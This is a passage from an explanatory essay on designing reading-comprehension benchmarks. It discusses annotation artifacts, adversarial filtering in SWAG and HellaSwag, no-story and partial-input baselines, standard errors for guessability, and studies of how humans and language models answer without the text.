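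In both versions, people wrote the right endings under one set of instructions and the wrong endings under another. Any such difference can leave patterns in the options that a model can learn to use, even if nobody can identify them. Later repairs can be judged by how much of the difference they remove.

Giving writers better instructions is the easiest repair, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Schwartz and colleagues tried their style classifier on COPA, an older test with two options per item. One item gives the sentence "I put my plate in the sink" and asks whether the explanation is finishing a meal or skipping dinner. COPA's writers had been told to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the classifier scored 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But COPA has only 1,000 items, which Schwartz and colleagues say may partly explain the low score. In Sharma and colleagues'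 trial, writers received instructions about length, topic and tone, and the endings-only score was still 70.9%.

SocialIQA, a 2019 test by Sap and colleagues with about 38,000 three-option questions on everyday social situations, goes further by taking some of its wrong options from correct answers to other questions. The designers asked a worker a different but related question about the same situation, such as what someone needed to do beforehand instead of what they would want to do next, and used the answer as a distractor. The worker was trying to write something true and sensible, just like the person who wrote the correct option, so there's no reason for the distractor to sound negative or absurd. When the test came out, the best models still scored more than 20 points below people.

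This is a good method for questions about motives, because a story with several questions supplies its own distractors. But an answer about what happened beforehand may not suit a question about what happens next, and a model can detect this mismatch without knowing the situation. The reused answer may also be correct. In the earlier story, Mara gave away a concert ticket from her brother and told him she had lost it. "She had given it away" answers the question of why she missed the concert, but it would be a bad distractor for the question of why she lied, because it correctly answers that question too.

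### Discarding options that a model finds easy

Another approach keeps the writing process the same but removes options that can be judged right or wrong without the context. Zellers and colleagues did this for SWAG (2018), a set of 113,000 items that each describe a moment in a video and offer four sentences that might come next. The right answer is the video's real next caption, written by a person, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

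To hide the difference, they used *adversarial filtering*. A language model generates many candidate distractors for every item. The designers train a classifier on part of the data to tell real captions from generated ones, then run it on the rest. They replace distractors it easily rejects with candidates that are harder for it to tell from the real caption. They repeat this with new splits of the data until the classifier does little better than guessing.

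People scored about 88% on SWAG. Within months BERT, a new language model from Google, scored about 86%. Zellers and colleagues reported in *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced a successor test, that BERT still got about three-quarters of SWAG's items right when it was trained and tested on the endings alone. The filter had removed the traces that the older classifiers could detect, but BERT could detect others.

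HellaSwag used a stronger language model to write the distractors and BERT to filter them. BERT's score fell below 48%, while people scored above 95%. As with SagaScale's closed-book scores, the low score is partly due to the filtering, which kept the distractors that fooled BERT.

A filter can leave some distractors that are also correct, as can happen when writers try to make distractors tempting, so people would have to check every distractor that remains.

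### Having writers try to fool a model

Instead of filtering questions afterwards, a designer can have people try to write questions that a model gets wrong. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, compared this method with ordinary question writing. They took passages from seven sources, including the children's stories of MCTest, and collected 310 questions written each way from each source. They told all writers to make the answers hard to guess without the passage. Writers in the adversarial group also saw at once whether a model, UnifiedQA, had answered correctly. If it had, they could try again, and if it answered wrongly, they earned an extra dollar beyond the usual two.

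Sugawara and colleagues then tested a different model, DeBERTa, on the questions whose answers human checkers had agreed on. Guessing would score 25%.

| What DeBERTa was given | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest: passage, question and options | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| MCTest: question and options | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| MCTest: options only | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| All seven sources: passage, question and options | 91.0% | 76.9% |
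| All seven sources: question and options | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| All seven sources: options only | 34.7% | 30.6% |

On the children's stories, accuracy with the passage was about 10 points lower for adversarial questions. Accuracy without the passage rose from 39.8% to 41.5%, which could easily be chance, since each figure rests on roughly 225 questions. Across all seven sources, accuracy without the passage was three points lower for adversarial questions, which might be chance too. Trying to fool a model made the questions harder, but there is little sign that it made them depend more on the story. That isn't surprising, because a writer gets the bonus for any wrong answer from the model, whatever caused it.

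Much of the extra difficulty was also specific to UnifiedQA. Its accuracy on the agreed questions fell from 76% to 29%, while the average for eight other models fell from 85% to 71%.

Writers in the adversarial group also tended to ask general questions, such as which of several statements is correct, and they learned that questions involving numbers often fooled the model. The ordinary questions were more varied and included more easy "why" and "how" questions. A designer who wants questions about causes and motives would have to require them, because the bonus encourages writers to ask other kinds.

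Sugawara and colleagues found no strong clues to the answer in the options from either group. A model trained on the options alone scored 38.6% on new ordinary questions and 32.7% on new adversarial ones. Both scores are above chance, but far below what models achieved using only the Story Cloze endings. Careful selection of writers may have helped. Of 1,050 people who started the qualifying tests, 72 were allowed to write questions.

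### When a language model writes the options

The same problem arises when a language model writes the whole item. A model asked for the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones is following two different instructions, as the Story Cloze writers were. One result is the data science questions described earlier, in which every distractor contained a negation and the key did not. If a person writes the key and a model writes the distractors, as in SWAG, the options differ in author as well as instruction. Rules about length and grammar cover only the differences people have thought of, and the classifiers of 2017 detected many that nobody had anticipated.

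One design removes the advantage completely. The writer prepares two versions of a story and gives both the same two options, so that each option is right for one version and wrong for the other. For example, Mara misses a concert in both versions, but she gives her ticket away in one and leaves it on a bus in the other. The correct explanation is "She had given it away" in the first version and "She had lost it" in the second. A model that sees only the options, and always gives the same answer to the same pair, gets exactly one of the two questions right, however the options are worded. Another solution is to drop the options and have the model write its answers, but marking those answers is a problem too.

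## Testing whether the questions can be answered without the story

Researchers found the cues in the Story Cloze endings only after the test was published, but a designer can look for such cues before publishing a test. The basic method, the *no-story test*, is to give a person or a model the questions and options without the stories and count the correct answers.

*Guessability* is accuracy without the story, and *answerability* is accuracy with it. *Text informativity* is answerability minus guessability. If a model answers 90% of the items correctly with the stories and 40% without them, text informativity is 50 percentage points.

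All three figures are worth reporting, because a difference of 30 points could come from scores of 90% and 60%, on a test with many giveaways, or from 60% and 30%, on a test where even readers of the story often choose the wrong answer. Text informativity also depends on the number of options. If readers make no mistakes and guessers do no better than chance, it is 75 points with four options but only 50 with two.

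### Reviewers' ratings do not replace the test

*Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (Säuberli and Clematide, 2024) introduced a measure called text informativity and used it to compare items written by humans with items generated by Llama 2 and GPT-4. The human-written items came from online German courses by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and the texts were simplified news articles, not stories. Six native speakers guessed the answers to a set of items without the text, then saw the text and answered again. They judged each option separately as right or wrong, so chance accuracy was 50%.

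Text informativity, calculated from these readers' answers, was 0.294 for the human-written items, 0.259 for GPT-4's and 0.187 for Llama 2's. These figures come from only ten texts, and the 95% confidence intervals for the human-written items (0.220 to 0.367) and Llama 2's (0.115 to 0.262) overlap.

The six readers also rated every item from 1 to 5, with instructions that a good item should be answerable only after reading the text. Items with higher ratings tended to be more answerable, but ratings had no clear relationship with guessability. GPT-4's items, which were often easy to answer and easy to guess, got the most perfect ratings, 84 out of 180. Perhaps it is hard to judge whether someone could guess an answer you already know. Whatever the reason, hiding the text is a much better way to test whether an item needs it than asking reviewers.

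The easiest items to guess asked about events that many people already knew of. The hardest asked about the text itself, such as its main topic or what a person in it said. This suggests that a test writer could easily raise text informativity by asking what a character said instead of why she said it, but such a question would hardly test whether anyone understood the story. Säuberli and Clematide also note that their measure cannot detect items that a program could answer by matching words with the text.

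### Which parts to withhold

A tester can also withhold the question, or cut a few sentences from the text. Berzak and colleagues did all of this with RACE, the set of English exam questions for Chinese school students, and with OneStopQA, their own set of questions about *Guardian* news articles. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, separately for each condition so that it could learn to use whatever it was given. Random guessing would score 25%.

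| What RoBERTa was given | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Question and options | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| Options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| Passage and options, no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| Everything except the critical span | | 41.1% |
| Critical span, question and options | | 87.3% |

The no-story test comes first because it covers every way of answering without the text. If the score is well above chance, an options-only test helps locate the problem. On RACE, RoBERTa scored 15 points above chance with the options alone and gained another 7 when the question was added. On OneStopQA, it scored about 10 points above chance with the options alone and gained about 2.5 from the question. Most of RoBERTa's above-chance accuracy on both sets came from the options, so rewriting the questions would have done little to reduce it.

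Giving a model the passage and the options without the question tests whether it can find the correct answer by picking the only option that agrees with the text. RoBERTa did better on OneStopQA than on RACE in this condition, probably because the correct answer in OneStopQA is always stated in the passage or follows directly from it. This method is harder to use when the wrong options include true details from the story. In the story about Mara's concert ticket, the neighbour's daughter really was going to sing, so a model that hasn't been given the question can't reject that option as false.

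The last two rows of the table show a *span ablation*, which removes only part of the passage. Without the critical span, the part with the information needed to answer, RoBERTa's accuracy on OneStopQA fell from 86.0% to 41.1%, only 3.9 points above its score with no passage. Given only the critical span, it did as well as with the whole passage. So the questions depended on the sentences the writers had in mind. If accuracy had stayed at 70% without that span, the answer would have been available elsewhere in the passage.

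This is harder to do with a story, since the evidence for a motive is often spread over several sentences. The causal network shows which sentences contain the cause. For the question of why Mara missed the concert, a tester would remove the sentence in which she slips the ticket under the neighbour's door. The story is still complete without it, but the best explanation is now that she lost her ticket. A model that still chooses "She had given her ticket away" may have worked it out from the neighbour's remark that she couldn't get in. If it makes the same choice when that remark is also removed, it is probably using the answer options.

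For longer texts, a tester can reveal the text in stages. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, gave a model the first 10% of each text, then 20%, and so on. On written exam passages, its accuracy rose roughly in a straight line, which suggests that the answers were spread fairly evenly through the texts. On speeches for or against a proposal, the model identified the speaker's side 64.5% of the time from the first fifth and 65.0% from the full input, which was cut off at 512 tokens, about half of an average speech. A story test with results like those for the speeches would only check whether a model had read the opening.

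### Choosing the guessers

People and models often guess different questions correctly. Berzak and colleagues paid people on Prolific, a website for online studies, a bonus for each correct guess. Without the passage, these people got 39.3% of RACE questions and 31.9% of OneStopQA questions right, compared with 47.1% and 37.2% for RoBERTa. A person and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of RACE questions and 12% of OneStopQA questions. If their correct guesses were independent, we would expect about 19% and 12% (0.471 × 0.393 and 0.372 × 0.319). Knowing that RoBERTa had guessed a question correctly therefore barely helped predict whether a person would. Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned regularities from its training questions that people don't notice, while people relied more on general knowledge.

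People also disagree with one another, especially when they guess. In Säuberli and Clematide's study, agreement between readers averaged 0.68 when they had the text but only 0.14 when they were guessing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One colleague's guesses are therefore weak evidence about any particular item. For the OneStopQA pilot, Berzak and colleagues had 32 people guess the answer to each question, read the passage, then answer again with the passage hidden. Because the same people answered both times, the difference in scores can't come from one group being better readers. However, they already knew the question when they read the passage, which may have raised their scores a little.

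When the guesser is a model, it should be a strong one, because a weak guesser can make a bad test look sound. On QuALITY, Pang and colleagues' multiple-choice test on long texts, RoBERTa-large scored 26.4% without the texts, barely above chance, when it was trained only on QuALITY's own questions. It scored 40.4% on the same questions when it was trained on RACE first. The lower score alone would have suggested that the options contained no clues to the answers.

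Raina and colleagues note that a model trained to answer without the text gives a rough upper limit on what can be guessed, and that a model trained with the text scores lower when the text is removed. A designer with a few hundred spare items can train a small model on questions and options, then test it on items about stories it has not seen. Säuberli and Clematide prefer to prompt a chat model without any training, because a trained one can pick up patterns that no human test-taker would notice. That is a sound reason when the test is for language learners, but for a test of language models it makes sense to run both checks, since later models may train on the published items and learn the same patterns.

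Prompted language models have made this check easy enough to run routinely. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* uses them in place of pupils who answer without seeing the passage, on 79 items about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international study of primary-school reading. It calls the method a crude equivalent of a trial with people and recommends it to anyone developing or reviewing a reading test. Unlike most pupils, a model may have already seen a published story in training, so its score without the story may partly reflect memory of the text.

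### Getting a model to guess

Asked about a story it hasn't seen, a chat model may reply that it cannot know. Llama 2 did this so often that Säuberli and Clematide could not use its written answers. It helps to explain that the omission is deliberate. Their prompt told the model that the question and answer came from a comprehension exercise about an unknown text, and asked whether the answer was more likely to be right or wrong going by general knowledge. For an item with four options, a tester could write:

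> This question is about a story that you will not see. Choose the answer that is most likely to be correct, even if you have to guess. Reply only with A, B, C or D.

If the model still declines, the tester can take whichever answer letter the model gives the highest probability as its first word. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) scores models this way even on ordinary items, after a prompt that asks for the letter alone. When judging whether answers were right or wrong, Llama 2 leaned so heavily towards "right" that Säuberli and Clematide counted a "right" only when it had at least 98.5% of the probability, a cut-off they had tuned on 50 other texts. Comparing four letters needs no cut-off, but models also favour certain positions, so the tester should rotate the options and average the results.

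Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, so the tester has to report how often the model declined and what the score would be under different assumptions. Suppose a model declines 60 of 400 items and gets 153 of the other 340 right. Its score is 45% on the items it answered, 38% if each refusal counts as wrong, and 42% if each refusal counts as a quarter of a point, the average for a blind guess. The last figure is the fairest to compare with chance.

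The other settings should be the same with and without the story. If a model is allowed to reason at length before answering with the story, it should also be allowed to without the story, because reasoning also helps a model compare the options when it is guessing.

Each question should go in a separate prompt, because one question can help give away the answer to another. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave able American high-school students sets of questions without the passages and then asked how they had answered. The students most often said that they chose answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. These strategies also worked better than the others the students reported. The questions about Mara would be vulnerable to the same strategies. Someone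 who sees "Why did Mara say she had lost the ticket?" next to "Why did Mara miss the concert?" has good reason to suspect that she didn't lose it. If the published test will show several questions together, the designer should also run the no-story test that way and compare the two scores.

### How many items

A model that guesses blindly on four-option items will score around 25%, with some variation due to luck. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation and is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *n* is the number of items. With 400 items, it is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 2.2 percentage points. A blind guesser will score within about two standard errors of 25% in 95% of tests.

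| Items | Standard error at chance | Scores above this are unlikely to be luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 33.5% |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 31.0% |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 29.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27.7% |

A score below the line does not prove that the items can't be answered without the story. If a model gets 30 out of 100 items right, the test's true guessability could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. With 400 items, a model will score above the line only about four times in five on a test whose true guessability is 31%. A designer who wants to detect guessability about six points above chance therefore needs at least about 400 items.

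These figures are correct only if the items are independent, and questions about the same story usually aren't. If the plot is predictable, a guesser may get all of them right. With four questions per story and a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same story, the standard error for 400 items rises from 2.2 points to 2.7. Spreading the 400 items over more stories would reduce it.

Text informativity has its own standard error. Suppose a model gets 90% of 400 items right with the stories and 40% without them, and that 12 items are right only without the story. Text informativity is then 50 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. Because both scores come from the same items, the calculation should use the number of items the model got right only with the story and the number it got right only without it. Treating the scores as coming from two separate tests gives 2.9 points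 here, but the two standard errors differ more when the model tends to get the same items right both times.

Deciding which items to rewrite is harder than judging the test as a whole, because even on a clean test a model guessing without the story gets a quarter of the items right. Asking it each question four times, with the correct answer in each position in turn, and flagging the items it always gets right removes only the luck that comes from position. A model that picked a fresh option at random each time would be right all four times on one item in 256, but models don't guess that way. A model that favors the wording of a particular option will choose it in every position, and if that preference is unrelated to the correct answer, it will be right all four times on a quarter of the items. Reducing this kind of luck requires other guessers with different preferences. With 32 people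 guessing at random, scores on an item would mostly fall between 10% and 40%, so the 60% limit that Berzak and colleagues used in their pilot identifies items that are guessable well beyond luck, but it also lets through items that half of all guessers get right.

The probabilities a model assigns to the answer options give more information about an item than whether its single answer is right or wrong. *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie et al., 2022) proposes measures for test designers based on these probabilities. One is the effective number of options, which is four if a model without the text finds all four options equally likely, and two if it rules out two and finds the other two equally likely. It equals 2<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities in bits. An item with an effective number of two has a problem even if the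 model picks the wrong option. Another measure is how much the probabilities change when the model sees the text.

### Pupils and students without the passages

Education researchers ran this test on people long before language models existed. They call the property it measures *passage dependence*. J. Jaap Tuinman examined five major reading tests in the early 1970s, and his index of passage dependence was one of several. A later dissertation, *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, ranked the 60 items of a standard American achievement test by three such indices, using answers from 71 fifth-graders who had not been given the passages.

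The best-known dispute concerned the SAT, the American college entrance test. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues found that college students scored well above chance on the reading questions without seeing the passages, and that those who did well also tended to have high verbal SAT scores. After the College Board revised the test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported much the same result and classified more than 60% of the new items as flawed.

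Powers and Wilson were trying out questions for that revised test. According to Education Week (1994), they compared 350 students who had no passages with 10,000 who had taken the test normally. Students without the passages did worse, but the gap on individual items was at most 21 percentage points. The gap may be this small partly because Powers and Wilson chose verbally able students to answer without the passages. It might well have been wider if the same students had been tested both with and without them.

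Reading tests used to diagnose individuals have the same weakness, and it matters more there. In the Gray Oral Reading Test, a child reads stories aloud and then answers questions about them. Keenan and Betjemann reported in 2006 that people who had not read the stories answered 56 of the 65 questions in one edition at above-chance rates, and about 16 of them correctly more than 75% of the time. Children with reading disorders did worse than other children only on the questions that needed the story. A child who can't follow the stories could therefore get a respectable score. The publisher, PAR, says that open-ended questions in the current edition, GORT-5, ensure that the items depend on the passage. Open-ended questions remove the cues in the answer options, but a child can still answer some of them from general knowledge, such as why a character is carrying an umbrella.

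General knowledge seems to account for much of this. Coleman and colleagues gave 253 college students the questions from the Nelson–Denny Reading Test without the long textbook passages they were based on. The students got 44% to 47% right, when guessing among the five options would score 20%. They did best on the science questions, with about half right, and worst on the humanities questions, with about a third.

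In *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component*, a thesis on an English exam in Guangdong, China, Liang (2019) tested 343 school students with and without the passages. Questions about narratives depended on the passage more than questions about expository texts did, since what an invented character does is harder to know in advance than facts about the world. Factual questions depended on the passage more than inferential ones, and questions about the main idea or a word's meaning in context depended on it least. Using stories should therefore make a test of causes and motives more dependent on the passage, but most of its questions are inferential, which makes it less dependent than a test of facts.

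### Language models without the texts

Machine-reading researchers were slower to adopt the check. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) complained that many papers introducing a test did not report how well a model could do without the passage, or without the question. They ran both checks on five well-known datasets. Their models needed both a passage and a question as input, so they usually replaced the one being withheld with one from another item.

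Two of the five sets use stories. In the bAbI tasks, a program generates very short stories from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. On one of the 20 tasks, a model scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with the story. On four others, it scored over 80% from the story without the question. The Children's Book Test gives 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the 21st, and the model chooses among ten candidates. When the missing word was a verb, one model did slightly better without the 20 sentences (55.7%) than with them (52.5%). It still had the rest of the 21st sentence, which gives strong clues about which verb fits.

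The finding that people remember is that the Children's Book Test needs only its last sentence. It comes from giving one model the 20th sentence in place of all 20:

| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

Kaushik and Lipton limit this claim to some models. The model in the table was weak. Another of their models got 74.9% of the names right with the full passage and 50.6% with the passage replaced, a drop of 24 points, so it was using the earlier text a good deal. A model that can't use the first 19 sentences does about as well without them, and the table may show only that. To find out how much of a story an item needs, the tester has to cut the text for a model that can use all of it.

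Tests based on news and encyclopedia articles were harder to answer without the text. In the CNN set, where a model fills in a name missing from the summary of a news story, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the article. The designers had replaced every name with an arbitrary label, which stopped models from using what they knew about famous people. In SQuAD, where a model answers by marking words in a Wikipedia passage, scores fell from 79.1 to 4.0 out of 100 because the model had no passage to mark. Kaushik and Lipton recommend reporting such figures for every new test and repeating them in later papers that report better scores. They worry that authors have a reason to leave the figures out, because a paper may be easier to publish without an unflattering result.

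Figures are now available for more test sets. The QuALITY figures come from Pang and colleagues' best model, a version of DeBERTa. The figures for the other three sets come from the model that Raina and colleagues trained on an enlarged version of RACE.

| Test | Kind of text | Chance | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Three-quarters of questions on fiction, mostly science fiction | 25% | 43.3% | 55.4% (excerpts) |
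| CosmosQA | People's accounts of everyday events | 25% | 52.8% | 73.2% |
| Enlarged RACE | School and college exam passages | 25% | 59.1% | 86.8% |
| DREAM | Dialogues from English exams | 33% | 46.1% | 86.0% |

CosmosQA comes closest of these to testing causes and motives, since many of its questions ask for the likely cause or result of an everyday event. A model that had never trained on CosmosQA answered more than half of its questions without the text. General knowledge helps a lot because the texts are real accounts of such events.

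QuALITY's text informativity is only 12 points because the model tested could take in just a few hundred words of a story of several thousand. Careful human readers got 93.5% of the questions right, about 50 points more than the model's 43.3% without the story, and that gap is a better estimate of how much the stories contribute. Pang and colleagues' harder half of the questions, which most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text, was also harder for the model to guess without the story, at 38.2%.

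Text informativity is steadier when the person or model with the text is competent. On OneStopQA it was 48.8 points for both RoBERTa and the people on Prolific, although the people scored about five points lower both with and without the passage. On RACE it was 35.8 points for RoBERTa and 35.5 for the people. But when Berzak and colleagues brought 12 students into a laboratory to read OneStopQA passages more carefully, their accuracy with the passage was 95.3%, compared with 80.7% for the Prolific participants. Subtracting the accuracy of the Prolific participants who answered without the passage gives a text informativity of 63 points.

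Most of these figures come from models far weaker than today's, and none shows what a current model would score. A model that knows more about the world and about how people write tests should guess better, so a published guessability figure is best read as a minimum. The exception is a test that offers the same options for texts with opposite answers, like the two versions of Mara's story. Raina and colleagues used equal numbers of speeches for and against each of 50 topics, from a set called IBM-Debater. Without the speeches, their model scored exactly 50.0%, and a better model could not be expected to score higher.

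## What a high score without the story does and does not show

A high score without the story shows that the questions and options reveal something about the correct answers, perhaps with help from general knowledge or memory of the text. It doesn't show that a model uses this information when it also has the story, or that using it takes none of the skills the test should measure. A high no-story score is therefore not enough to conclude that a correct answer shows no comprehension.

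### How much of a score guessing could explain

Guessability and answerability can also be used to work out how much of a model's success above chance it could have had without the story:

> above-chance share = (guessability − chance) ÷ (answerability − chance)

For RoBERTa on RACE's exam questions, this share is (47.1 − 25) ÷ (82.9 − 25), or 38%. On OneStopQA's questions about news articles, it is (37.2 − 25) ÷ (86.0 − 25), or 20%. For people who answered the same kinds of questions on Prolific, the shares were 29% on RACE and 12% on OneStopQA.

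Berzak and colleagues, who measured these scores, give a lower figure for RACE, writing that 22% of RoBERTa's performance could in principle come from patterns in the questions and answers. However, RoBERTa beat chance by 22 percentage points without the passage, which is 38% of the 58 points by which it beat chance with the passage.

The formula is exact for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. If such a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers to four-option items, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. If RoBERTa were such a model, its scores on RACE would mean that it knew 77% of the answers with the passages and 29% without them, or 38% as many.

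The 38% is an upper limit on what shortcuts could have contributed only under some assumptions. The model that guesses without the passage must find every cue in the questions and options that the model with the passage could use. RoBERTa probably came close, since it was trained to guess, but a model that is only prompted may not. The passage must also offer no shortcuts of its own, such as matching words.

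Finally, the cues must not mislead. Suppose the longest option stands out in 40% of items, and it is the key in half of these and a distractor in the other half. A model that always picks it, and guesses blindly on the remaining items, will score 20% + 15% = 35% without the story. The formula for *k* then gives 13% as the share of items the model answers correctly without guessing. The true share is 20%, and the estimate is too low because the misleading cues reduced the score.

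Even when all these assumptions hold, the share is only an upper limit on how often the model guessed, because a model that could have guessed an answer may still have got it by reading the story.

### Whether models use the cues they could use

Researchers have mostly studied this with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. In SNLI, a large set of such pairs, RoBERTa got 70% right when trained and tested on the second sentence alone, and 91% with both sentences.

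Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A student who can't see the first sentence of each example has to cheat to get the answers right, but one who sees both sentences may still learn to do the task properly.

To test whether the models used the context or only cues in the second part, researchers took 600 examples from SNLI and a related set, all of which a model could get right from the second part alone or by counting words. They rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed, and left the part with the cues as it was. In one example, the second sentence says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original first sentence, she is walking the ox in a green field. In the new one, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. A model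 that used only the second sentence would still answer "false", which is now wrong.

RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited SNLI examples right, and about 75% of the others. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% in one group of 50 where the answer had changed from "neither" to "true". The overall figure is also well below the 91% RoBERTa scored on ordinary SNLI examples, although the edited ones may have been harder. So RoBERTa used the context most of the time, but the title's "they don't" is too strong. In their conclusion, they more carefully call scores on partial inputs "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

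Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that how much models use a given part of the input depends on the dataset. They replaced one part of each example with the same part of another example chosen at random, so that it no longer related to the rest, and counted how often a model changed its answer. On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, models changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On three reading comprehension sets, they changed them more than 95% of the time, even though models trained on only part of the input had scored far above the baseline on those sets too.

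That is encouraging for reading tests, but those three sets allow "no answer" as a response, and it is fairly easy to notice that a passage about martial arts doesn't give Ana's profession. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could pass just by matching words, because a random passage shares few words with the question.

They also found that GPT-3 became less attentive on MNLI as they put more solved examples in its prompt. It changed its answer 93% of the time with no examples and 62% of the time with nine, while its ordinary accuracy went up. The higher accuracy was not a sign of better reading, since the examples may have taught GPT-3 the cues or, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, it may have memorised the dataset.

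Papers on quite different tests now also distinguish between a cue existing and a model using it. One example is *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which is about models that judge where an AI agent went wrong.

### When guessing takes skill

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, question whether answering from the options alone is always a fault. They gave 12 language models 1,000 questions from each of three knowledge tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly college-level subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Each model answered with the question and options, and again with only the options. In each case, it answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

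All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning helped less with this than with ordinary answering, significantly raising accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test without the question, compared with 25 with it. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score only slightly.

They then read 180 pieces of options-only reasoning about ARC items, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, and sorted the strategies into five kinds:

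| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Choosing "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Ruling out false options | Rejecting a food chain in which rabbits eat mice |
| Noticing patterns | Seeing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | Seeing oil, coal, trees and aluminium, and supposing that the question asks which is renewable |
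| Using shallow cues | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

All but the last use knowledge or reasoning that might reasonably earn credit on a science test. On ARC, reasoning that used shallow cues was also more likely to end in a wrong answer, but this pattern was not clear on MMLU.

When a model guessed the question from the options alone and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that options-only accuracy isn't enough to show that a test or a model is flawed, because a model may have worked out the question and then answered it.

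The gap between 83% and 9% does not show whether the models guessed the question before or after choosing an option. A model that picks "trees" for some other reason, and then writes a question to fit that answer, will probably produce the one about renewable resources. If it picks "aluminium", it will produce a question about metals. Choosing the right option therefore makes a matching question likely, even if the question played no part in the choice. The models may also have been trained on these public tests. None of the guessed questions had exactly the original wording, but a model can retain the gist of a question without its wording.

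Written reasoning is limited evidence, since a model may reach its answer in a way it doesn't write down. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked for this in three ways. Models mostly kept the same answer whether or not they reasoned first. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked. When the researchers tampered with the options in 42 items, for example by listing the key twice or replacing it with "banana", the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

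These checks would have caught reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. But a justification written for an answer the model had already chosen would pass the first two. A duplicated option is also much easier to notice and mention than a correct answer that is slightly longer than the distractors. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence" of how a model might have succeeded.

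A model's reasoning can still help a writer repair an item. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini chose the engine, the correct answer, giving as its reason that the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle. This is only one item, but the reasoning showed which option needed changing.

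### Whether the defence works for a reading test

A science item tests knowledge of science, so a model that works out the missing question and answers it from what it knows about science has used the knowledge being tested. But a story item is about one particular story, and a model that hasn't seen that story cannot have understood it, no matter how well it guesses.

One argument for giving a high score without the story some credit is that guessing well and reading well draw on some of the same skills. To guess why Mara said she had lost the ticket, a model has to suspect a lie and think of something she might want to hide. A reader of the story also has to work out what she was hiding. Powers (1995) reanalysed students' answers to SAT reading questions given without the passages, and described this as verbal reasoning in the paper's title, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal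 Reasoning Task*. Students who guess well also tend to have high verbal SAT scores.

*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that questions that were hard for students without the passages also tended to be hard for ordinary test-takers. The paper concludes that the reading task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension". The correlation with verbal scores doesn't settle whether the task measures reading comprehension, because the verbal score includes the reading questions. If those questions reward good guessing, good guessers will have higher verbal scores whether or not they read well.

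The objection is stronger for a test meant to measure whether a model followed a story. A no-story score is some evidence of how well a model reasons about people's motives in general. But a model that guesses motives from general knowledge will do worst when a character has an unusual reason for acting, which is when a reader most needs the story.

A correct answer to a guessable item is weak evidence of comprehension, so the original conclusion that it shows *no* comprehension is still too strong. Suppose a model that follows the story gets 95% of items right, and a model that ignores it gets 80% of the guessable ones right. The model that follows the story is then about 1.2 times as likely to answer a guessable item correctly. On items where the model that ignores the story gets only 25% right, it is 3.8 times as likely. A test made up mostly of guessable items therefore needs far more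 items to tell the two models apart.

### BenchMarker's rule for shallow cues

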